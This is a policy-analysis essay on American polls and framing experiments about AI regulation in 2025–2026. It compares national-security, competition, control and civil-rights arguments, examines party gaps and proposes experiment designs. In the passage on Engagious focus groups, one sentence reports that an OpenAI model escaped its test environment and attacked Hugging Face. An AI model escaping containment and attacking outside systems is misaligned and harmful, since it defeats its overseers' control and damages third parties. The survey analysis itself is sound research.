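Polls are better evidence than agency comments of what Americans in general think about AI rules, because pollsters choose whom to question. But many respondents first hear of a policy when the pollster describes it, as happened with the Clipper chip in the 1990s. In 2025 and 2026, almost every pollster who asked found that most Democrats and most Republicans wanted rules for AI. Answers varied much more when pollsters mentioned national security or China, and most of that variation seems to come from wording.

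Poll results also depend on how the pollster finds respondents. For a probability panel, the pollster selects people at random from the whole population and persuades them to join. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up online to take surveys. Pollsters weight both kinds, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the electorate in age, race, education and past votes. But they cannot correct for differences they have not measured, and volunteers may care more or less about technology than other people do. The margin of error describes how much a random sample's result would usually vary by chance, so it is only a rough guide for an opt-in panel.

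### Two questions about testing

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The respondents came from opt-in web panels supplied by Cint. The institute weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points.

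In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 71 per cent of respondents supported and 13 per cent opposed a bill they were told Congress was considering. It would make developers of the most powerful AI systems run safety tests before release, "including tests to ensure these systems cannot be weaponized by bad actors". Respondents also read that supporters thought the bill would prevent large-scale harm and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology, while opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

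In another question, respondents read that the government had been working with major AI companies to let its own experts test advanced models before release. The tests would "focus on national security risks", such as help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. Supporters said this would catch serious dangers early. Critics said it could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over private companies. Fifty-nine per cent favoured the testing and 23 per cent opposed it.

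Among both Democrats and Republicans, 72 per cent supported mandatory tests. For national security testing, support fell to 65 per cent among Republicans and 56 per cent among Democrats, a gap of nine points. Independents were closer to the Democrats, with support falling from 69 to 56 per cent. Opposition nearly doubled among Democrats, from 15 to 28 per cent, but rose only from 14 to 18 per cent among Republicans.

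Republicans as well as Democrats liked the national security version less, so the poll doesn't show that security wording wins over Republicans. It doesn't establish that the wording puts off Democrats either, because the institute changed far more than the wording. The mandatory tests were proposed in a bill in Congress, and companies would have had to run them. The national security tests were part of an existing arrangement between the executive branch and willing companies, and government experts ran them. Only the national security question included the objection about influence over private companies. The institute also asked about mandatory tests late in the survey, after asking whether AI might escape control. Both questions contained security language, since the bill was partly about weapons and adversaries.

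The institute reports that it used random splits for some topics, but its published results mark no split for these two questions. An experiment on security wording would have described the same proposal to everyone and added only a security sentence for a randomly chosen half.

Distrust of the president may explain part of the Democrats' fall. In this sample, 94 per cent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's performance, and his administration was running the tests. But the institute also asked about an executive order to create a formal safety review, which it said White House officials were considering. Trump had signed an order for voluntary review eight days earlier. The proposed order had the support of 64 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans. Democrats evidently did not reject everything connected with his White House, and some may have disliked the idea of officials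 and companies working together.

### Where the party gaps fall

The institute's other questions allow a rough check of whether security wording reliably appeals more to Republicans than to Democrats. If it does, Republicans should lead on every question that contains it.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Republican lead | Security language in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 72% | +11 | China, Russia and other adversaries |
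| National security testing by government experts | 56% | 65% | +9 | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks |
| Required cybersecurity protections at AI companies | 65% | 71% | +6 | Foreign governments obtaining technology |
| Formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% | +2 | None beyond public safety |
| Mandatory safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 | Weaponisation, adversaries |
| A permanent legal basis for CAISI | 67% | 66% | −1 | Cyberattacks, bioweapons |
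| Government-led instead of company-led standards | 67% | 61% | −6 | One mention of national security |
| Safety review instead of a focus on helping American firms | 74% | 62% | −12 | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks |

Questions that use security language appear at both ends of the table. Republicans lead most clearly on measures aimed at foreign rivals, and Democrats on questions that made respondents choose between government authority and companies' freedom. The state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed in 2021 divided similarly, agreeing on the problem but not on what government should do about it.

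The question format may explain some of this. Respondents could support or oppose each of the first six measures, but for the last two they had to choose between stronger oversight and a lighter approach. A Republican might support safety tests and still prefer a lighter approach when given the choice.

Most of the gaps are also small. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If the weighting adjustment in the institute's overall margin of error also applies to these smaller groups, a gap must be about ten points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps on export controls and in the last row reach that threshold. The nine-point gap on national security testing falls just short, and the six-point gaps on cybersecurity and government-led standards fall well short.

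The institute describes the partisan differences as "negligible" and calls the gap on export controls the widest in the study, but its own results include wider gaps, such as the one in the last row of the table. When it asked people to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans chose the ban. Its printed questions always put the supporters' argument before the critics'. Most people in both parties probably want some regulation, but party still affects how much they want, especially when the alternative is leaving companies free.

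Republicans have for some time been more supportive than Democrats of measures against foreign rivals. In a survey of 1,040 Americans that TIME reported before the 2024 election, 73 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats agreed with keeping AI from adversaries like China.

### Rules against the lead over China

Several pollsters have tested the competition version of the framing by asking voters what they would give up in exchange for rules. In 2025 Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as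 quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans. The result is more credible because a sponsor worried about falling behind had little to gain from it. But 79 per cent of the sample also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Change Research, a polling firm, tested wording closer to the argument that politicians make. It surveyed 2,299 registered voters from 23 to 28 March 2025, and a majority in each party preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive globally. From 3 to 7 April 2026 it surveyed 2,702 registered voters, this time saying that stricter rules might mean losing the lead in AI to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters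 still chose stricter rules. Swartz describes Republican support less strongly this time, saying that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The reference to China may have reduced Republican support, but so may a year in which a Republican president kept talking about the AI race.

The Politico Poll of September 2026 found opinion much more closely divided. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Even so, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down "and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Many, particularly Trump's voters, put a high priority on keeping the country's lead.

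Poll respondents were willing to give up speed for data security but hesitated to do so to avoid extinction, partly because the polls described the tradeoff differently. Gallup described it as slower development, which sounds harmless to somebody who already thinks AI is moving too fast. Politico described it as falling behind, which means losing to a competitor.

The polls also asked about different policies. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which suggests continuity, though Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not explore which rules people had in mind. Politico asked whether to slow the technology itself. A person can reasonably want safety tests and still oppose a general slowdown.

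The date of a poll matters less than its wording. Two weeks after Politico's poll found an even split, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86 per cent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent would not.

Mentioning China does not always weaken support for caution. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly conducted the poll by phone and online, sampling at random from a national voter file. As Balara (2025) describes the options in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, China was a reason for speed, but the careful option included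 no warning about losing to China.

The competition version does better when the pollster doesn't mention the downsides of deregulation. In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes a federal ban on state AI laws, published voters' reactions to several quotations shown without the speakers' names. One was David Sacks's call to cut red tape and "do everything we can to help our companies win". *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 35 per cent agreed, 21 per cent disagreed and 44 per cent took neither side. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are generally sceptical of accelerationism, but this result fits poorly with that conclusion because more people agreed with the statement than disagreed.

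All the questions about losing a lead assume that the United States has one, and few Americans are sure of that. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adult panel members from 22 to 28 June, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent thought the two were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. A respondent who thinks China is already ahead might reject rules because the country needs to catch up, or accept them because there is no lead to lose.

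Pew also found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important (Pew Research Center, 2026). The total of 77 per cent is almost the same as Gallup's 79 per cent. An advocate can accurately report that more than three-quarters of Americans want the country to lead in AI, or that fewer than half care much about it.

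### Agreement at home, disagreement abroad

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked people to rate several goals without having to choose between them. It interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

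In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave human control a high priority, but Republicans were more likely to prioritise competition with other countries. Democrats were more likely to say that AI was developing too quickly, by 76 per cent to 54 per cent. The margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026), so chance is very unlikely to explain the 22-point difference.

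Other pollsters found the same pattern. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026, 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. But when Fox asked whether the country should coordinate its AI rules with others or act independently, 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Gallup found that 58 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies.

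Voters in the two parties therefore agree more about controlling AI companies at home than about dealing with other countries. Campaigners who argue for testing because models might be dangerous appeal to something voters in both parties already want, while those who argue mainly from rivalry with China raise a subject that divides them more. The dangerous-capability and competition framings may have opposite effects on party agreement, although polls alone cannot confirm that.

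It is less clear whether AI safety groups lose support by talking about weapons instead of loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. But the AI Policy Institute got its highest figures on control, with 84 per cent of respondents agreeing that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address and 86 per cent wanting a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The institute included counterarguments in its questions about testing but not in those about control, so the difference of 13 points or more between the off switch and mandatory tests is not evidence that control is the more popular frame.

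### Which party voters trust

If voters came to see AI as a security issue, the party they trusted more on security might gain. In autumn 2026, however, polls differed on which party voters trusted more on AI itself. Republicans led by 42 to 40 per cent in the New York Times/Siena poll, within the margin of error, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans led.

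A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats, based on a telephone and online survey of 1,074 likely voters on 16, 17 and 20 September. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the Democrats 13 points ahead. AP-NORC found the parties almost level, as did a March NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reproduced.

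| Poll | Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Neither or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March 2026 | Voters | 19% | 20% | 33% neither good, 24% about the same |
| New York Times/Siena, published 15 September 2026 | Voters | 40% | 42% | Not part of the reported result |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Adults | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |
| Quinnipiac, published 29 September 2026 | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 13% volunteered no difference |

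These polls differ partly in how easily respondents could avoid choosing a party. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, or both equally, and only 44 per cent picked one. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 82 per cent named a party. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, and 71 per cent named a party. Many Americans apparently will name a party when pressed but have little confidence in either. Even among party supporters in the AP-NORC poll, only about half said that their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

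That explains the size of the figures but not why Democrats led in one poll and trailed in another. The most likely reason is that opinions on this question are weak, so small differences in wording or order can change people's answers. Quinnipiac doesn't seem to have reached more Democrats, because their leads on other issues were no larger in its poll. They led by 6 points on the economy and 3 on immigration, compared with 7 on both in the New York Times/Siena poll. Opinion may have moved during September, when AI company insiders were publicly warning about the technology and Trump was attacking so-called doomers, but AP-NORC interviewed people late in the month and still found a tie.

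In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points on AI among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women. Pew similarly found that men and older people were more likely than women and younger people to consider leading the world in AI important. The competition version of the security argument may therefore appeal to voters who already lean Republican on AI, without converting many others.

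### Voters are not organised groups

Pollsters interview individuals, so a 72 per cent result among both Democratic and Republican voters does not mean that any Democratic and Republican organisations will work together on a testing bill. A sample of 1,000 people probably includes almost nobody who works for a chipmaker, publishes open-weight models or litigates for the ACLU.

The pollsters also asked little about what divides those groups. None of the questions above was about publishing model weights, keeping a review framework secret, or giving the armed forces unconditional access to a company's models. The AI Policy Institute's question on export controls combined "software and hardware", so someone who wants to stop chip sales to China gives the same answer as someone who wants to stop Americans from posting weights. Open-source advocates might support the first policy and would fight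 the second. The encryption alliance of the 1990s united over similar objections about secrecy and publication, which a general question about safety rules cannot measure.

Few people are likely to choose a candidate because of AI rules. Quinnipiac reported that 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, but people can state that preference without voting on it. When it asked which party was better on seven issues, 16 per cent offered no opinion on AI, compared with 4 to 6 per cent on the other six. Republicans seem especially undecided about their own president's record. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 40 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18 per cent disapproved and 42 per cent were not sure. Undecided voters may later follow party leaders.

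To measure the effect on votes more directly, the Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and six states, and randomly varied the party and AI position of a hypothetical candidate. Candidates of either party gained support by backing companies' liability for harm to children. Republican candidates in the most strongly Republican states lost support if they favoured limiting state regulation of AI. The researchers, Toscano and Stone, advise readers to take what people say about changing their votes "with a grain of salt". None of the three positions they tested was about national security, so the results cannot show whether a security argument wins or loses votes. Randomised message tests, which vary only the argument, are better suited to measuring whether it changes opinions.

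Campaigners and legislators can still use polls by choosing the results that suit them. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reported in May that only 13 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted strict rules or broad principles. A Republican who supports regulation can cite these results, but so can a company that accepts broad principles and opposes strict rules. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough.

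The AI Policy Institute emphasises that only 16 per cent of its respondents, and 20 per cent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. But another 50 per cent chose to let states regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation", which is compatible with the industry super PAC's goal of a federal law that replaces the state ones. The institute did not ask about the details that would determine whether those respondents would accept a weak federal law, or one justified by the race with China.

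## Experiments that change the frame

In a framing experiment, researchers ask everyone the same question and change only the argument people read before it, which is assigned at random. Polls such as the AI Policy Institute's, by contrast, often change the policy along with the wording. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups nearly alike in party, age, trust in government and all other traits, including ones nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. The experiment measures only the effect of the whole message, so if an article combines a warning about war with a quotation from a celebrity, researchers cannot separate their effects.

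No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to read either a national security argument or a safety or civil rights argument for the same AI rule. The closest substitutes are a 2021 email experiment on state legislators and a survey experiment published in 2019. Newer studies test other arguments about AI, or ask about war without varying the argument.

### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

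In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. The researchers randomly varied whether the email told a story, offered neutral facts with a fact sheet, or, as the control, gave only basic background about the think tank. They also randomly varied whether it emphasised technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. One competition story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China. One ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

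Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, their paper on the experiment, reports that factual emails raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 100 out of 1,000 control offices had engaged, a 34 per cent increase would mean 134 offices, a rise of 3.4 percentage points.

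The competition and ethics emails drew about equal interest within each party. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because officials so often discuss AI as a matter of innovation. In 2021, at least, a campaigner could apparently open with either China or a wrongful arrest without losing the attention of either party.

Attention does not necessarily mean support, though. A legislator might open a story about China because she agrees with it, because she expects to vote against whatever follows, or because an aide handles the inbox. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report null effects from four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which is a reason not to use clicks to predict votes. The emails also covered only part of the current argument. The competition theme mixed economics with geopolitics, and neither theme dealt with models that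 terrorists could use as weapons or that people might lose control of.

The experiment is also old for this subject, since it dates from 2021. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were the most likely to engage, and far fewer legislatures are new to AI now. When it was run, ChatGPT did not exist, and no president had told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in the name of competing with China. Jacobson and colleagues describe how early openings for bipartisan agreement narrowed. Competition was also a less common theme in politics then. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found it in 187 of 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019, compared with 413 for ethics and 417 for economic innovation.

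Today, a Republican legislator who receives an email about beating China will probably recognise the president's argument, and a Democrat may too. The parties could therefore respond quite differently to the same six emails. Repeating the experiment would cost little and show whether they do.

### A warning about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a survey of 2,000 Americans, set an argument for staying ahead of China against warnings about the race itself. All the respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. The other respondents each read one of three short news articles:

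- The country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- An arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

The respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

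*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, reports that the articles did little to change people's views, except that the one quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. A percentage change on an agreement scale depends on where the scale starts, so the figure is better read as a noticeable fall than as an exact quantity. The argument for staying ahead of China had no clear effect. It may be a weak argument, or everyone, including the control group, may already have read the same point in the introduction about an arms race.

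The Musk result is difficult to interpret because the article quoting Hawking gave the same warning about war and had no clear effect. The messenger may have mattered, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have weakened the warning. The result could also be luck, because three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant about a quarter of the time. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that between 12 and 15 per cent of each group gave no opinion, so the articles did not put some kinds of people off answering.

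Many respondents did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The correlation was −0.12 among people who read the Musk article, so the warning made the choice look slightly more like a trade-off. A politician who says the country must either race or cooperate is therefore describing a conflict that most of these people did not see.

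Neither statement was about regulating American companies. Someone Musk persuaded to oppose military spending might still have opposed a testing law. The experiment gives some reason to think that a warning about the race changes minds more than a call to win it, but the evidence is one of six results and dates from years before most Americans had used a chatbot.

### Good news, bad news and real incidents

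Longer messages can move opinion on regulation. In May 2024, researchers showed Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for health care, jobs, education and public safety. A control group read only a definition of AI. The article on risks raised the importance people placed on federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The article on benefits made people more favourable to AI but did not reduce their support for regulation. Neither article was about China or weapons. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skim. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient than the controls, which weakens the comparison a little.

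*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment on 2,142 Americans. People who read that AI could help the environment became less favourable to regulating it and more favourable to subsidies. Perhaps an optimistic message reduces support for regulation mainly when it addresses the worry behind that support. If so, telling voters that America is winning the AI race would not reassure those who worry about their children or their jobs.

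Researchers have tested rights arguments separately. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments on 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. All the messages were about bias in AI. The results cannot be compared with those of the arms-race experiment to find the stronger argument, because the two teams questioned people years apart about different outcomes. The control group also read nothing before answering the questions, so some of the effect may come from reading anything at all about AI.

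The most recent message tests were focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, which the research firm Engagious held on two days in July and two in August 2026. Participants turned a dial to record how they felt about a message as they heard it. The tests did not use random assignment, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports neither a control group nor the number of participants. The tests can show which sentences people find implausible and why, but they cannot measure how much an argument changes opinion.

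In the July round, the script supported its warnings about catastrophe by quoting Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the firm credits the story with a sizable persuasive effect. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the story may not account for the whole effect. The finding is still plausible, because people who distrust technology executives have little reason to accept their predictions but can believe that a break-in happened without relying on the executives' word.

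Conservatives in these groups worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also objected that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of the men who made this standard competition argument still supported a binding international agreement. That is surprising, given a Fox News poll in which 6 in 10 Republicans preferred independent rules to coordination with other countries. The men may have been thinking of a treaty that restrains China, while Fox's respondents may have been thinking of foreigners restraining America. The groups were too small to test this explanation, but a larger study could.

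Participants also supported six specific measures whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, incident reports, an off switch and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were receptive to the specific measures. An advocate could therefore put a chip control that appeals to hawks in the same list as a testing rule that appeals to safety groups. The organisations behind those measures may not accept the same list, however, and persuasive messaging will not win over a chipmaker.

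A national security argument also competes with everything else a campaigner might say. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined experiments on more than a thousand political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that promised to protect workers from AI, at the expense of the companies that profit from it, increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The experiments measured support for a party, not for AI regulation, and the firm reported no separate result for security messages. In the same presentation, the firm asked 6,594 people to choose between help for workers who lose jobs to AI and incentives for American companies to outcompete the world. Respondents preferred help for workers by 58 per cent to 20, and Trump voters preferred it by 50 to 24. The wording disadvantaged the competition option, which included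 the statement that companies would profit "while eliminating jobs in the US".

Campaigns run many randomised tests of this kind and publish few of them. Somebody may already have compared a security argument with a rights argument without publishing the result. The published tests may also be unrepresentative, because organisations have more reason to publish results that help them.

### Does a military setting change what people want?

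Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a choice experiment in December 2025 on 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each. The proposals varied at random on three features: whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could calculate how much each one affected the choice.

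Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, or roughly 56 per cent against 44. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

Respondents made these choices for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks of each. Their preference for safety was about equally strong in all three settings, which suggests that a defence setting did not make people more willing to give up caution for speed. They showed no clear preference between government and firms for the workplace but wanted government in charge for policing and warfare. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

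The military setting thus made people more favourable to both state authority and international limits, though only the support for state authority fits the military-need version of the framing. Americans were among those who most preferred safety, but they had no clear preference between national and international rules. That average could reflect Democrats and Republicans wanting opposite things, as the Fox News poll found, or most Americans not caring. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences across the seven countries combined, but there could still be a split within one of them.

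People here were choosing rules for different uses of AI, in offices and in war, whereas a framing experiment would describe the same rule to everyone and justify it in different ways. "Safety" may also have meant different things in the two settings. In the workplace it probably suggested protection from a bad machine, while in war some people may have taken it to mean protection from an enemy. And putting innovation first is a milder idea than beating China, which none of the proposals mentioned.

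Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal tasks to killing without human approval. Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as the AI became more autonomous. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. A month later, Anthropic refused to give up two limits, one of them close to this use, so the company took a stand on an issue where the public was already uneasy. The main findings did not cover its other limit, on surveillance.

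Jungherr and colleagues expected people who considered AI risky to oppose military AI, but those people were somewhat more supportive of it. The researchers suggest that some respondents see dangerous technology as a strategic necessity because they would not want only the enemy to have a weapon that frightens them. If they are right, safety groups that emphasise how powerful and dangerous AI is may unintentionally strengthen the case for giving the armed forces access. But the survey measured attitudes without random assignment, so it cannot show that fear of AI causes support for military use. The strongest predictor of support was a belief in AI's benefits, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy.

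A foreign rival may matter more than a military setting. In a pilot experiment that Zhang and Zu presented in a 2025 conference poster, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, 199 Americans read about an AI or electric-vehicle technology and said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The researchers randomly described its owner as domestic, from a friendly country or from a competitor. Foreign ownership lowered support for encouraging use by about half a standard deviation in their simpler analysis. The poster's average scores were higher for friendly countries than for competitors, but one of its regression estimates has the opposite sign, so little can be concluded about that difference until the researchers finish the full study, which they plan to run with 2,200 people in each of the United States and China. If foreign ownership does have a strong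 effect, it could help American developers who want Washington to keep Chinese open-weight models out, and hurt open-source advocates who think a model's origin should not matter.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would describe one rule to everyone, for example that developers must let government experts test their most capable models before release. Each respondent would then read one of four messages of equal length:

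| Reason given | What respondents would read |
|---|---|
| None | A neutral description of how the rule would work |
| Dangerous capability | Terrorists or hostile governments could use an untested model to build weapons or break into banks |
| Loss of control | Developers might be unable to stop a model that acts against their instructions |
| Civil rights | A faulty model could deny people jobs or lead police to arrest the wrong person |

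Half of the people in each group would also read that the rule could make the country lose its lead over China, because people in real debates hear both sides, and an argument that persuades them on its own may fail once they hear a reply. The researchers should separately vary whether the National Security Agency or a civilian agency runs the tests. Otherwise they could not tell whether a civil libertarian disliked the security argument or the agency usually associated with it.

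The main obstacle is size. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual five per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

people, where p is the share who support the rule and d is the difference to be detected. If about 60 per cent support it, finding a five-point effect takes about 1,500 people per group. The groups in the arms-race experiment had about 500 each, enough to detect a difference of roughly nine points on a yes-or-no question.

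Finding out whether an argument works differently on Democrats and Republicans is harder, because researchers must estimate the argument's effect in each party and then subtract one from the other. That doubles the number of people needed for every combination of party and message. With four messages and two parties, detecting a ten-point gap between the effects would take about 6,000 partisans, and a five-point gap about 24,000. Most party gaps in the AI Policy Institute's poll were under ten points, so researchers running a small experiment could easily miss the effects that matter and conclude that framing does nothing.

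Even a large public experiment would not show how organised groups behave. To study that, researchers could work with EFF, an open-source foundation and an AI safety group that were willing to consider a joint letter on the same testing rule. Each organisation would randomly divide its mailing list into groups and send each group the letter with a different opening paragraph. Researchers would then compare how many people signed each version, since signing a letter takes more commitment than answering a survey. If the Advocacy Coalition Framework is right, changing the paragraph should have little effect on how many EFF members sign, because their beliefs about state power are settled. If a security argument lost many EFF signatures but gained many from the safety group, that would be direct evidence that the framing divides them.

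Leaders and staff usually decide which letters an organisation signs, and there are too few of them for a simple comparison. A choice experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's would get more data from each person. If 150 staff members each compared ten pairs of proposals, the researchers would have 1,500 choices, though these would be less informative than choices from 1,500 different people because one person's answers tend to be similar. The proposals could vary the reason given, the agency in charge, any exemption for open-weight models, whether officials publish the test criteria, and which other organisations have signed. Varying the signatories would show how much support a proposal loses when a particular organisation signs it. A civil liberties lawyer might accept a testing rule but refuse to sign beside a defence contractor, or might sign beside almost anyone if the criteria are public.

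Professionals, however, would see what the researchers were doing. If an EFF employee chose a licensing proposal under one argument, opponents could quote that choice, so some professionals would answer as they thought their organisation should. The researchers would need to keep answers anonymous and combine results from several organisations before publishing them, which would hide some of the differences they set out to find.

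## Civil libertarians and government control of AI firms in 2026

The Trump administration moved against Anthropic twice in 2026, and both times civil liberties groups that often criticise AI companies defended it. In February the Pentagon cut the company off for refusing to lift its limits on military use of its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Because the groups signed court briefs and public letters, these episodes are better evidence about alliances than voter surveys are.

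### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

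In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude in place of its remaining restrictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on lethal decisions. He argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

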